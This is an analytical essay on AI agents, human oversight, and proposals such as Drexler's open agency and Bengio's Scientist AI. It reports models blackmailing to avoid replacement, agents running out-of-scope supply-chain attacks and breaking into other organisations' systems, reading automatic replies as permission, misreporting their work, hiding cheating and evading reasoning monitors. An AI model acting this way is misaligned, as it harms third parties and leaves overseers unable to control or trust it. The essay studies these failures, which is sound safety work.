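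Speed is a large part of the reason companies might reduce human steering. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. Customer demand is another reason. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says laboratories try to make AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also worries about commercial pressure. He and his colleagues wrote in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the leading companies were increasingly focused on general agents that could do almost any task people do. He founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, partly to develop safer alternatives away from the market.

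Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to slow the loss of understanding without people having to read everything. Independent auditors would pick a sample of research projects and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI, as in a thesis defence. If they couldn't, work on that project would stop until they could. This should delay research only modestly because most projects would never face an audit, but the delay would grow sharply if many teams failed. Bodkin and colleagues know of no frontier laboratory that has committed to such a rule.

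### What keeps people in the process

Companies don't remove every check that slows them down. A check is worth keeping, in money terms, if

p × q × L > c,

where *p* is the chance that an action is bad, *q* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* is what the bad action would cost the company, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose it costs £50 to have someone read a purchase order for the factory, one order in a thousand is badly wrong, and the reader catches half of those. If a bad order costs £20,000, the check saves £10 on average and the company will drop it. If a bad order costs £1 million, the check saves £500 and the company will keep it.

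This fits the evidence that companies stop reading small code changes, where *L* is usually low, while leaders keep control of large decisions, where it is high. It also shows how checks might disappear without anyone deciding that safety is unimportant. Because *p* falls as systems become more reliable and *q* falls as people lose practice, a check may stop being worthwhile even though the rare failure would be a disaster.

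Liability raises *L*. If a factory poisons a river, the people downstream bear most of the damage unless a court makes the company pay. Regulation can also require a check whether or not the check is profitable. Drexler notes that in biomedical research the law already requires human oversight of matters such as clinical use, so oversight is part of the task. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can understand what the systems can and can't do. But The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare catastrophes may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

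People also stay involved because AI systems are unreliable. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A company that removed those people would lose many of the successes. One fault can be ruinous when nobody can intervene in time. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software.

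OpenAI and Anthropic both lost training time in 2026 after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so extra supervision that slowed OpenAI's training by 3% and prevented one such pause a year would have saved more time than it took.

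The later delays were larger. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered training its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. But OpenAI imposed these delays on itself, and a competitor willing to continue after a similar incident would have avoided them.

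## How a single general agent could become dangerous

People fear that a single general agent could work towards something nobody wants, and that nobody could stop it. Several things would have to go wrong first. Training would have to produce goals that persist from one situation to the next and differ from the ones the developers intended. The goals would have to be open-ended, so that more money, computers and time always helped the agent achieve them. The agent would have to plan and act without anyone reading its plans. It would also have to be too powerful for people to correct the error once they noticed it.

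The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a detailed version of this argument in a 2021 report. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* explains that he makes each step conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore lead to a large disagreement about the conclusion. If each of five steps had an 80% chance of being true, there would be about a 33% chance that all five were true. If each had a 50% chance, that would fall to about 3%.

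### Why a goal might call for power

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones. Drexler lists five of these: preserving itself, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. He also recalls an example the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave him in about 1990. An agent whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess could have a reason to turn everything it can reach into chess-playing machinery.

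Whether an agent has reason to gain more resources and avoid being switched off depends on the form of its goal. As a simpler example, suppose an agent controls the pumps at the battery factory, and its goal is to pump as much water as possible. Every extra pump helps, and every hour the agent is switched off reduces the total. If its goal is instead to have one tank full at five o'clock, another pump adds nothing once the tank is full, and the agent has no reason to still be running at six.

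The second goal is much safer, but some of the problem remains. At noon the tank is only half full, so the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off until five. It can also never be certain of success. Suppose its sensor leaves it 99% sure that the tank is full. A second sensor might raise that to 99.9%, and a lock on the outlet valve might raise it further. If the goal covers only the tank, each of these steps is worth taking. If the managers ask it to *keep* the tank full, the job never ends, and anyone who might want to drain the tank becomes an obstacle.

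Counting costs limits how far an agent will go to make success more certain. If a full tank is worth £10,000, raising the chance of success from 99% to 99.9% is worth £90. An agent that counts costs would buy a £50 sensor to get that increase, but not a £500 lock. Its developers therefore have to limit the time and spending as well as the result, and make the agent count harm to other people against a plan.

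Drexler makes nearly the same point in chapter 19 of the 2019 report. If any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, as Bostrom also argued, a superintelligent system can serve a small goal. Drexler writes that pursuing long-term power would waste resources in a task with limited scope and duration, such as translating a sentence. He is right as long as the developers penalise the waste, but Minsky's chess player is an example of what can happen if they don't.

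An agent might not pursue power even when power would be useful to it, a distinction that *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* takes from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. The agent might fail to notice that power would help, or it might have other values that rule out taking it. So even if power is useful for most goals, concluding that an agent would seek it requires a further argument about how the agent reasons.

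### What training selects for

Drexler replies to the rest of the argument that developers choose whether the dangerous conditions hold. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) traces the opposite intuition to biology. Every intelligent creature people have met is a product of evolution, which put self-preservation first because animals that failed to preserve themselves left few descendants.

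AI developers adjust a model's parameters to reduce its errors on training tasks, and they keep the designs that perform well. Nobody scores a model on whether it continues to exist. Drexler compares this to breeding domestic animals, which people selected for usefulness, leaving them somewhat less able to survive in the wild. He thinks training by default produces systems that apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a task.

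He applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The "reward" is a signal that the training program uses to change the model, and the model doesn't necessarily want it. For example, training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play.

Drexler names several ways goal-seeking could still arise. Language models learn from text by and about people, who want to stay alive and often want power, so a model can act on the same desires in contexts that prompt it. Reinforcement learning, design choices and commercial pressure could also produce persistent goals. He calls the result "contingent agency", and argues that developers can manage it through training, design and governance because it isn't built into intelligence itself. In his 2019 report, he warns that a money-making reinforcement learner with internet access could bet against a company's shares and then crash a power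 grid.

He worries more that selection will produce systems that are very good at pleasing people. Social media companies optimised for attention, which led to addiction and polarisation without any program acting to gain power. Here too, the systems served a goal that their developers didn't fully intend, but the remedy would be a better measure of what helps people.

The argument from selection is strong against the idea that anything intelligent must want to survive, but it is weaker as a forecast of what useful systems will be like, because persistence is often useful. Selecting for a useful trait can also produce unwanted behavior, as with some sheepdogs that were bred for herding and also chase cyclists.

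### How long tasks could bring persistence

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that an AI system can hardly be able to finish long projects without "wanting" something. By "wanting" he means only that the system keeps turning back towards some target whatever gets in its way. His reason is that a long project runs into too many surprises for anyone to write the whole plan in advance. A researcher can't list every experiment beforehand, for example, because each result changes what to try next. Soares adds that the target need not be the one the system's developers trained it to pursue.

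Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that users can ask a system at every stage which action would best achieve X, and that it can answer just as well about Y if they change the prompt, so they control what it "wants". The case for danger requires wants that people can't change or test, and Christiano thought Soares had switched from the harmless meaning of the word to the dangerous one.

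Chess programs support Christiano up to a point. They plan many moves ahead but do nothing if somebody tips over the board. Another commenter replied that one has to look at the whole system. Even if a language model has no goal, a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step towards X and carries out each answer does pursue X. The owner can still change X, unless one of the steps interferes with that.

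Reinforcement learning could reward such interference by accident. Suppose a coding agent attempts a task 100 times and is denied a permission each time. It stops and asks in 60 attempts, and in the other 40 it works around the denial and finishes the task. If the developers reward only finished work, training strengthens whatever the agent did in those 40 attempts. They could instead score a justified stop as a success and an unauthorised workaround as a failure, but they would have to recognise both.

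Both sides accept that an agent needs some persistence to finish a long task. They disagree about whether developers can train an agent to persist through technical obstacles and still defer to people, which is partly an empirical question.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic tested something close to this in 2025. In its best-known scenario, an engineer planned to replace the model Claude Opus 4, and the model could threaten to reveal the engineer's affair. According to Willison, Anthropic tested 16 models in such scenarios, and models from every developer misbehaved in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Some leaked sensitive information to competitors. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

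The scenarios were fictional and left the model no acceptable way to succeed, so the rates don't measure how often an agent would blackmail anyone in ordinary work. But they show that models can act on self-preservation, rather than just write about it, even when no one has trained them to survive.

Anthropic now thinks most of the behaviour came from the text the model first learned from, and that later training did too little to discourage it. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company blaming "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted of chat without tool use, and its effects didn't carry over to agents. Anthropic's explanation fits Drexler's account of copied human behaviour well.

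It also fits his claim that developers can correct such behaviour. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test. It also found which kinds of training worked by measuring how often a model misbehaved when a test tempted it to.

| What the developers added to training | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the model resisting similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
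| The same examples, with the model's ethical reasoning written out | 22% | 3% |
| Documents about Claude's principles, and stories of AI systems behaving well (blackmail test only) | 65% | 19% |

A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised *users* facing ethical dilemmas, worked as well as the examples with written reasoning. This is encouraging because the advice examples had little in common with the test, so they shouldn't have helped much if the model had only learned to recognise it.

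A perfect test score is evidence only about situations like those in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on artificial temptations, but it misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training. A follow-up that Anthropic published in 2026 looked for misbehaviour across a wider range of simulated jobs and describes agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy. Anthropic says its audits can't yet rule out a scenario in which Claude chooses to take catastrophic action.

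### Two pictures of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found more serious behaviour in GPT-6 Astra when it tested the model before release in a simulated security exercise, with OpenAI's blocking software switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (placing harmful code in software that other people install) on software outside the scope of the exercise. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed such attacks in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

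AISI then reworded its instructions to limit the exercise to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It had often asked for permission, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

OpenAI's tests found nearly the opposite. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, compares OpenAI's figures with the independent findings.

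| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target, in OpenAI's test (Socket) | 48% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | Baseline | About half as many |
| Completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack, in AISI's test (Help Net Security) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both sets of results could be right. Astra may follow its limits better than Sol in everyday coding and in the situations OpenAI tested, but worse in AISI's exercise. Ability also affects AISI's figures, because they count completed attacks. If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, the totals would be almost exactly the same as AISI's. AISI also saw more unsanctioned activity of several kinds from Astra, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if it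 did, a model that attempted attacks as often as another but succeeded more would be more dangerous to its targets.

AISI considers the main limitation of its test to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behavior in response. AISI says only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. Some agents have exceeded their permitted limits on live networks, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

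AISI had a smaller incident in a cyber evaluation with live internet access, where it found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, spread over 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, which AISI accepts as a possible contributing cause. Some apparent disobedience may therefore come from badly specified tasks, although clearer instructions didn't fully solve the problem in the September test.

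### Persistence and permission in GPT-6.1

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra bears on the dispute between Soares and Christiano. The company designed the model to do difficult work from start to finish with little human involvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests, the model sometimes continued without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It was also less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to reduce effort when a task gets hard. Mint describes OpenAI as having to choose between a more persistent model and one that did only what it was authorised to do.

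Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off too. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes her saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work. We would expect this if training for long tasks strengthens persistence of every kind. But the evidence comes from press accounts of one model, and OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that varies only the amount of such training.

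OpenAI tried to fix the problems with more of the same kind of training, keeping the underlying model for further reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Its next release suggests that this partly worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI, quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so the problems of GPT-6.1 weren't an unavoidable result of progress. But both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

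### One wrong goal or scattered mistakes

An agent that makes mistakes isn't necessarily pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose the battery factory needs 100 tonnes of steel a week. One agent orders 130 tonnes every week, while another alternates between 70 and 130. Their average squared errors are the same, but after 50 weeks the first agent has ordered 1,500 tonnes too many and the second has ordered the right total. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance.

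The classic fear is of something like bias, where an agent with one persistent wrong goal would keep pushing in the same direction and its gains would add up. Scattered mistakes can still ruin a factory, and they may be harder to predict, but they are unlikely to combine into a long effort to gain power. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving an agent the same task many times and checking whether it goes wrong in the same way.

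AISI's headline figure, attacks completed in 29.2% of runs, is consistent with an agent that always aims to attack and usually fails, or with one that forms the aim only in some runs. Asking for permission fits poorly with a fixed hidden aim, but reading an automatic reply as approval looks more like the agent reasoning towards a conclusion it already favoured. In the blackmail tests, the models behaved coherently within each scenario, but the scenario supplied both the goal and the threat.

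In several of these cases the agent was pursuing the job people had given it. OpenAI reports that Sol took its two unsanctioned actions in AISI's incident while trying to reach the simulated network it was supposed to attack. AISI also found that every model it tested for cheating tried to take a forbidden shortcut towards a goal. These agents had bounded tasks with a definite end, but limiting the result didn't keep them to permitted actions. In the same way, wanting a full tank at five o'clock gives the pump agent a reason to tamper with the valve. There is therefore much better evidence that agents overreach in pursuit of an assigned task than that they have lasting goals of their own.

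### Whether people could still correct the agent

People can correct an agent more easily if they can see what it plans to do. Current models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI systems to monitor it. AISI found that the models often didn't mention cheating in this reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some cases, and more likely to show signs of knowing it was being tested. So requiring a single general agent to write down its plan gives less protection than it seems to, unless somebody also checks its actions.

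People have so far been able to stop the agents they caught. AISI ended every run of its cyber evaluation within an hour of the alert. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got onto the internet during training. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. Anthropic trained the blackmail out of later models, at least in the test.

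In all these cases, people still owned the computers, controlled the power supply and could do without the agent. An agent would be dominant if this were no longer true. It might not need to resist being switched off. If one system ran the electricity grid, the ports and the hospitals' supplies, switching it off could do so much damage that nobody would dare, and an error in its goals would persist because people depended on it. Two and a half hours would also be a long time for a system able to copy itself elsewhere in minutes.

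None of the tests measured whether an agent could reach that position or hold it. AISI's results support one part of the argument by making it harder to assume that a capable agent will respect its limits, but they provide little evidence about whether a violation could grow into lasting control. Anthropic wrote that its models weren't yet capable enough for a tendency such as blackmail to pose a catastrophic risk. Successful shutdowns of today's agents are equally weak evidence that people could shut down a much more powerful one, since today's agents had little chance of preventing a shutdown.

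### The safety case for a single agent

A single agent also has safety advantages. The simplest is that developers can concentrate on testing one model with one set of permissions. An agency with ten components has 45 pairs that might interact badly and over a thousand possible combinations, and people keep changing each component's instructions.

Testing has limits even then. If an agent passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule, which is high for a system that takes millions of actions. The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the agent behaves the same way in both, but an agent that recognises tests may behave differently during them.

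A model with good values could behave well in situations that nobody tested. Anthropic's results give this some support, because training on advice and principles improved behaviour in unrelated scenarios. But an open agency that uses the same model in every role would also benefit, so this is a better argument for training models well than for giving one model all the authority.

A single agent makes responsibility clearer in one respect, because the company that built it has fewer others to blame. In an open agency, if the factory poisons the river, the planner's developer can blame the critic, the critic's developer can blame the managers, and everyone can blame the handoffs. But an open agency also records which person approved which plan, while a single agent's owner can say that the agent decided. In both designs, a court would have to hold some person or company responsible, and clear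 rules about that may matter more than the number of systems.

The best argument for a single agent is that it would see the whole of a harmful plan and could refuse to carry it out. Suppose the managers decide to discharge solvents into the river at night. With a system of separate components, they can have one order pipes, another schedule a pump and a third edit the maintenance log. Each task looks innocent, and limiting what each component knows, which Drexler recommends for safety, makes the crime harder to notice.

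An agent that can refuse a harmful order can also refuse a correction that it mistakenly thinks is harmful. Developers could reduce this risk by training the agent to decline work openly but never to resist being stopped, retrained or replaced. That would protect the river from this agent, but the managers could still switch it off and find a more obedient one. An open agency could provide much of the same protection by showing the complete plan to an independent critic with the power to halt the work, as long as the managers can't quietly remove the critic.

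## Whether the danger returns inside the components

Dividing a system into components may not make it safe if one of the components is dangerous by itself. Soares raised this objection in a 2022 dialogue with an imaginary version of Drexler, who suggests splitting AI into separate services. Soares argued that either the services would lack whatever makes intelligence powerful and couldn't do the work that matters, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to pose the whole problem of alignment, that is, of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. He cautioned that he had probably misunderstood some of the proposals in his imaginary dialogues.

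Separate copies of a general model can do many tasks about as well as one continuous conversation, so there is now less reason to expect divided systems to be too weak to be useful. But they work this well because a general model fills every role, which is what Soares warned about. The planner for the battery factory knows chemistry, law and finance, and can work out how a supplier or a city council will react.

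The dilemma then depends on whether such abilities come with goals that training can't control. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", his term for a point at which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains while the good behaviour it learned in training does not. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have children but didn't stop them from inventing birth control. He also expects much of the gain in ability to come from outside training, just as people owe their technology more to culture and textbooks than to their genes. Recent evidence is mixed. The effects of Anthropic's training on advice and principles carried over to unrelated tests, but GPT-6 Astra, which stayed within its limits in OpenAI's tests, exceeded them in AISI's. These results neither show nor rule out the sudden break Soares describes.

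### How a planner can be dangerous without acting

Yudkowsky and Bostrom made an older argument that doesn't depend on a sudden break. A planner that searches widely for effective plans can return a dangerous one even if the planner itself never acts. This is one reason to agree with Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky that an advanced tool would fail in much the same way as an advanced agent. In Bostrom's version, as Drexler summarises it, a system that only answers questions recruits people as unwitting tools. To do this, it would have to be good at modelling the outside world, making plans and talking to people. Drexler accepts that customers will want design systems with all these abilities.

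Suppose the managers ask for the plan most likely to deliver 20,000 battery packs a year within three years. Cancellation is one of the main ways such a project fails, so a plan scores better if it makes cancellation very expensive, for example by promising suppliers huge penalties. The planner will tend to rank hard-to-stop plans highly just by comparing chances of success, without caring about the factory or its own survival. Instrumental convergence can therefore appear in a plan even when the planner has no goals.

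A wider search makes this more likely. If one possible plan in 100,000 scores extremely well for a bad reason, a planner that considers 10 plans has about a 0.01% chance of finding one. A planner that considers a million will find about ten and put them at the top of its list. The company could limit the search to avoid this, but it would also lose many of the good plans it wanted the planner to find.

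### What the other safeguards would catch

In chapter 26 of the 2019 report, Drexler divides the planner as well, with separate parts to specify the request and to generate, simulate and score designs. None of these parts is meant to improve itself or maximise something in the world at large, which makes a planner with hidden goals less likely. But the dangerous plan remains possible, because the parts that generate and score designs still search widely.

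The managers also see competing plans and discard most of them. A rival plan without the cancellation penalties would show them that the factory doesn't need them. But the managers discard the plans that look worse, and a plan that is hard to cancel may look better on the measure they asked for. Planners that answer the same question may also find the same trick. Competition gives less protection against a planner with its own aim, because that planner doesn't have to win every time. If the managers choose its plan a quarter of the time, it has about a 94% chance of winning at least once in ten decisions.

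Such a planner might also win by misleading the managers. Drexler would score each plan on its value if people carry it out, which removes the reward for flattery. In chapter 25 he adds that the planner can then offer several options with different mixes of cost, benefit and risk, with no reason to push any of them.

This protects the first decision, but a long project has later ones. Say a plan is worth 10 if the managers continue past the eighth month and nothing if they cancel. If there is a 70% chance that they will continue, its score is 7. A plan that delays bad news might raise the chance to 95% and the score to 9.5. Developers could score each plan as though the managers will approve every later stage, but a plan would then get no credit for being easy to stop. Scoring one short stage at a time works better, though it favours plans with quick results. Drexler also notes that his method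 doesn't prevent options that satisfy the request in a perverse way. Avoiding those depends on the quality of the options and of the assessments.

A critic could catch the cancellation penalties by reading the contracts, which is far easier than designing a factory. Drexler would also give the system models of what people tend to object to, so it might raise the issue of the river even though the managers never mentioned it. Checking is much harder when control software has a subtle fault, or when a plan causes harm ten years later. A critic that can catch those problems may have to be as capable as the planner, and would then face the dilemma Soares describes for proposals to train a second AI system to report what the first has learned. If the second system can't keep up, it will no longer be able to interpret the first, and if it can keep up, people need some reason to trust it. An open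 agency can at least use several critics and show the managers where they disagree, which helps unless the critics all fail together.

The planner also can't carry out its own plan. But Drexler concedes that an adviser inevitably affects the world through its clients' actions, so the distinction between adviser and agent "can blur". The contracts' penalties bind the company just as firmly whether the managers or the planner signs. Keeping execution separate gives the managers time, because they release money stage by stage and can refuse any order, but this helps only if they understand what they are approving.

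### Whether people can still read the plans

Unlike a written plan, the reasoning text that a model produces before it answers doesn't have to be used by anyone else, though it may help the model. The model can reach an answer for reasons it doesn't write down, or write in a shorthand that people can't follow, and the answer may be just as good. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that reasoning had become harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra. A company that relied on reading its planner's reasoning would have lost some protection by moving to the newer model.

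Other components need the plan to do their work. If the plan doesn't show where the heavy machines go, the foundation designer can't design the floor. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep plans clear, which they don't have for reasoning text. The managers can also test whether a plan is clear by giving it, with no other information, to engineers or another developer's model and asking them to carry out part of it and predict the result. And if the task systems act only on the written plan, an intention that the planner leaves out can't guide them.

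Clear instructions can still hide their purpose. Anyone can understand an order to install a second valve on an outlet pipe without knowing what the valve will do in combination with 40,000 other instructions. Length is also a problem, because a 10,000-page plan would take one person more than eight working weeks to read at two minutes a page. The managers will instead read a summary, which is another piece of advice that could mislead them.

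Soares has a deeper doubt about readability, because he expects very capable systems to invent abstract concepts that people's tools can't interpret. A scientist who had learned to decode an animal's visual cortex would similarly struggle with a human brain thinking about topology. He understands Drexler to be proposing a language for the components that is expressive enough to be useful but not enough to be dangerous. That limit is hard to place, since a language that can describe a factory's contracts can also describe its cancellation penalties. But people can usually tell when they don't understand a plan, and they can refuse it, though this may mean giving up some of the best plans.

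### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a very capable component that would have no goals. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Both represent their uncertainty. If asked whether the river will stay clean under a certain plan, the system might weigh several theories of how solvents spread and give a probability of 83%. It wouldn't try to keep the river clean or get the plan approved. The paper suggests using the system for scientific research, to block harmful actions by agents, and to help build more intelligent AI safely.

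The proposal responds to what Bengio's laboratory, LawZero, calls implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may not be able to detect in the system's answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces it to two parts of ordinary training: models learn to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and developers then reward answers for their effect on the people who rate them. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though doing so didn't help with the task their users gave them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio points to the recent incidents in which agents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, although those agents did have an assigned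 task.

To avoid imitation, Scientist AI would learn from data that separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Direct measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs count as facts, and nearly everything else counts as a claim. The system has to infer whether each claim is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why someone made it. The system is meant to treat a story about a robot that fights to survive as evidence about storytellers and their readers, rather than copy the robot.

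The ground survey for the factory shows how this works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the ground is wet, and a surveyor writes that it is dry. If surveyors write "dry" 90% of the time when the ground is dry and 30% of the time when it is wet, the chance that it is wet falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%.

If the seller of the land paid the surveyor, who would write "dry" 80% of the time even on wet ground, a "dry" report lowers the chance that the ground is wet only to 18%. A system that stored "the ground is dry" as a fact would lose this difference.

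Answers of this kind are Bayesian posteriors. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it on a fixed set of data. Bengio and colleagues call an answer "honest" if it is meant only to estimate this posterior. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

### Training without a stake in the result

Accuracy alone doesn't prevent a predictor from steering events. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right each turn. The prediction influences the move, so any probability between 25% and 75% that the predictor gives for "right" becomes the true probability. If it gives 70%, the marker has a 70% chance of moving right. The predictor could therefore push the marker towards a chosen place while making only accurate predictions.

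They therefore require training to be "consequence-invariant". Developers may train the system to predict the consequences of its answers, but may not use those consequences to reward it or choose between versions of it. Formally, if the prior and the past give no reason to distinguish two possible futures, swapping them must not change the training.

In the example, left and right are mirror images. If a predictor treats them alike and pushes the marker right when it is three steps right of the start, it must push equally hard to the left when the marker is three steps left. It therefore can't steer the marker from both sides of the start to a point five steps to the right. It could still steer the marker back to the start, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They apply the requirement to the training process, not to every predictor it produces,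 because an imperfect predictor will make some lopsided errors, so they need a separate argument that those errors won't be dangerous.

### The main result of the safety case

The safety case concerns a predictor that sits inside a larger system.

| Term | Meaning | Example at the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | A network that gives the probability of a statement in a given context | An 18% chance of wet ground, given the seller's survey |
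| Explainer | A model that proposes unobserved statements which might explain the evidence | "The surveyor tested the ground only in summer" |
| Scaffold | Program code that questions the Predictor, calls other tools and decides what to release | Code that sends each plan for a safety check |
| Guardrail | The Predictor, used to estimate how much an answer or action would raise the odds of a stated harm | Blocks a plan that makes a poisoned river too likely |
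| Dangerous Predictor | One that would raise the odds of that harm beyond a set limit, even with the Guardrail in place | Repeatedly rates steps towards a poisoned river as safe |

Imagine sorting untrained, random predictors into groups according to how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a group. Bengio and colleagues prove that at every stage of training

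chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short if *C* is assumed to be finite, so the safety case depends on whether *R* and *C* are both small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If 1% of predictors made an error on any given turn, and the errors were independent, the share that made errors on all 10,000 turns would be 10^−20,000. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training encourages harm.

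The chatbot figure is much too reassuring, because a network's errors on similar questions are rarely independent. A predictor that underestimated all slow psychological harm could make the 10,000 errors because of that one fault. If 1% of the predictors in a group had the fault, *R* would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also accept that dangerous predictors might be much more common if the harmful errors barely affected the training score. Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly, but researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, though finding none wouldn't prove it.

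The Guardrail also has to work over a whole deployment, even when the Predictor is perfectly honest. It compares the odds of harm from releasing an answer with the odds from giving no answer, and it blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds by at least a set threshold. If 1,000 answers each raised it by 0.01, and the effects added up, the odds would grow about 22,000-fold. A one-in-a-million risk would become roughly 2%. Developers would have to limit the total increase as well as the increase from each answer.

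Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, but they propose testing whether a trained system treats "X is true" differently from "someone said X", including after paraphrase and translation. They also suggest adapting an existing language model as a trial, although the full design would start from an untrained one. They state what the data labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) rightly describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. That case doesn't cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes.

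### Objections to a predictor without goals

Predictions can change what they predict. Suppose a battery supplier has a 5% chance of going bankrupt if its customers stay calm and a 60% chance if a gloomy forecast scares them off. A forecast of 5% and a forecast of 60% would then each prove accurate over many such cases. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Scaffold chooses between such forecasts by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. This is a reasonable answer, but it means choosing a forecast partly for its effects. Those effects could also influence training over several generations of the system. If a company kept only the versions its customers liked, it would be selecting for consequences again, even if each training run followed the rules.

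A system trained to predict might also contain a goal-seeking process that nobody can detect from its answers. Writing about an earlier proposal for truthful AI, Soares said that nobody knows how to keep a very capable system directed at any chosen target, and that truth is a harder target than most. Bengio and colleagues would reply that they are training the system towards a posterior rather than giving it the goal of telling the truth. The Explainer also has to state in words the hypotheses it relies on, and its training score gets worse if they don't support the conclusion. They accept that this only partly solves the problem, since a network may hold beliefs that it never puts into words.

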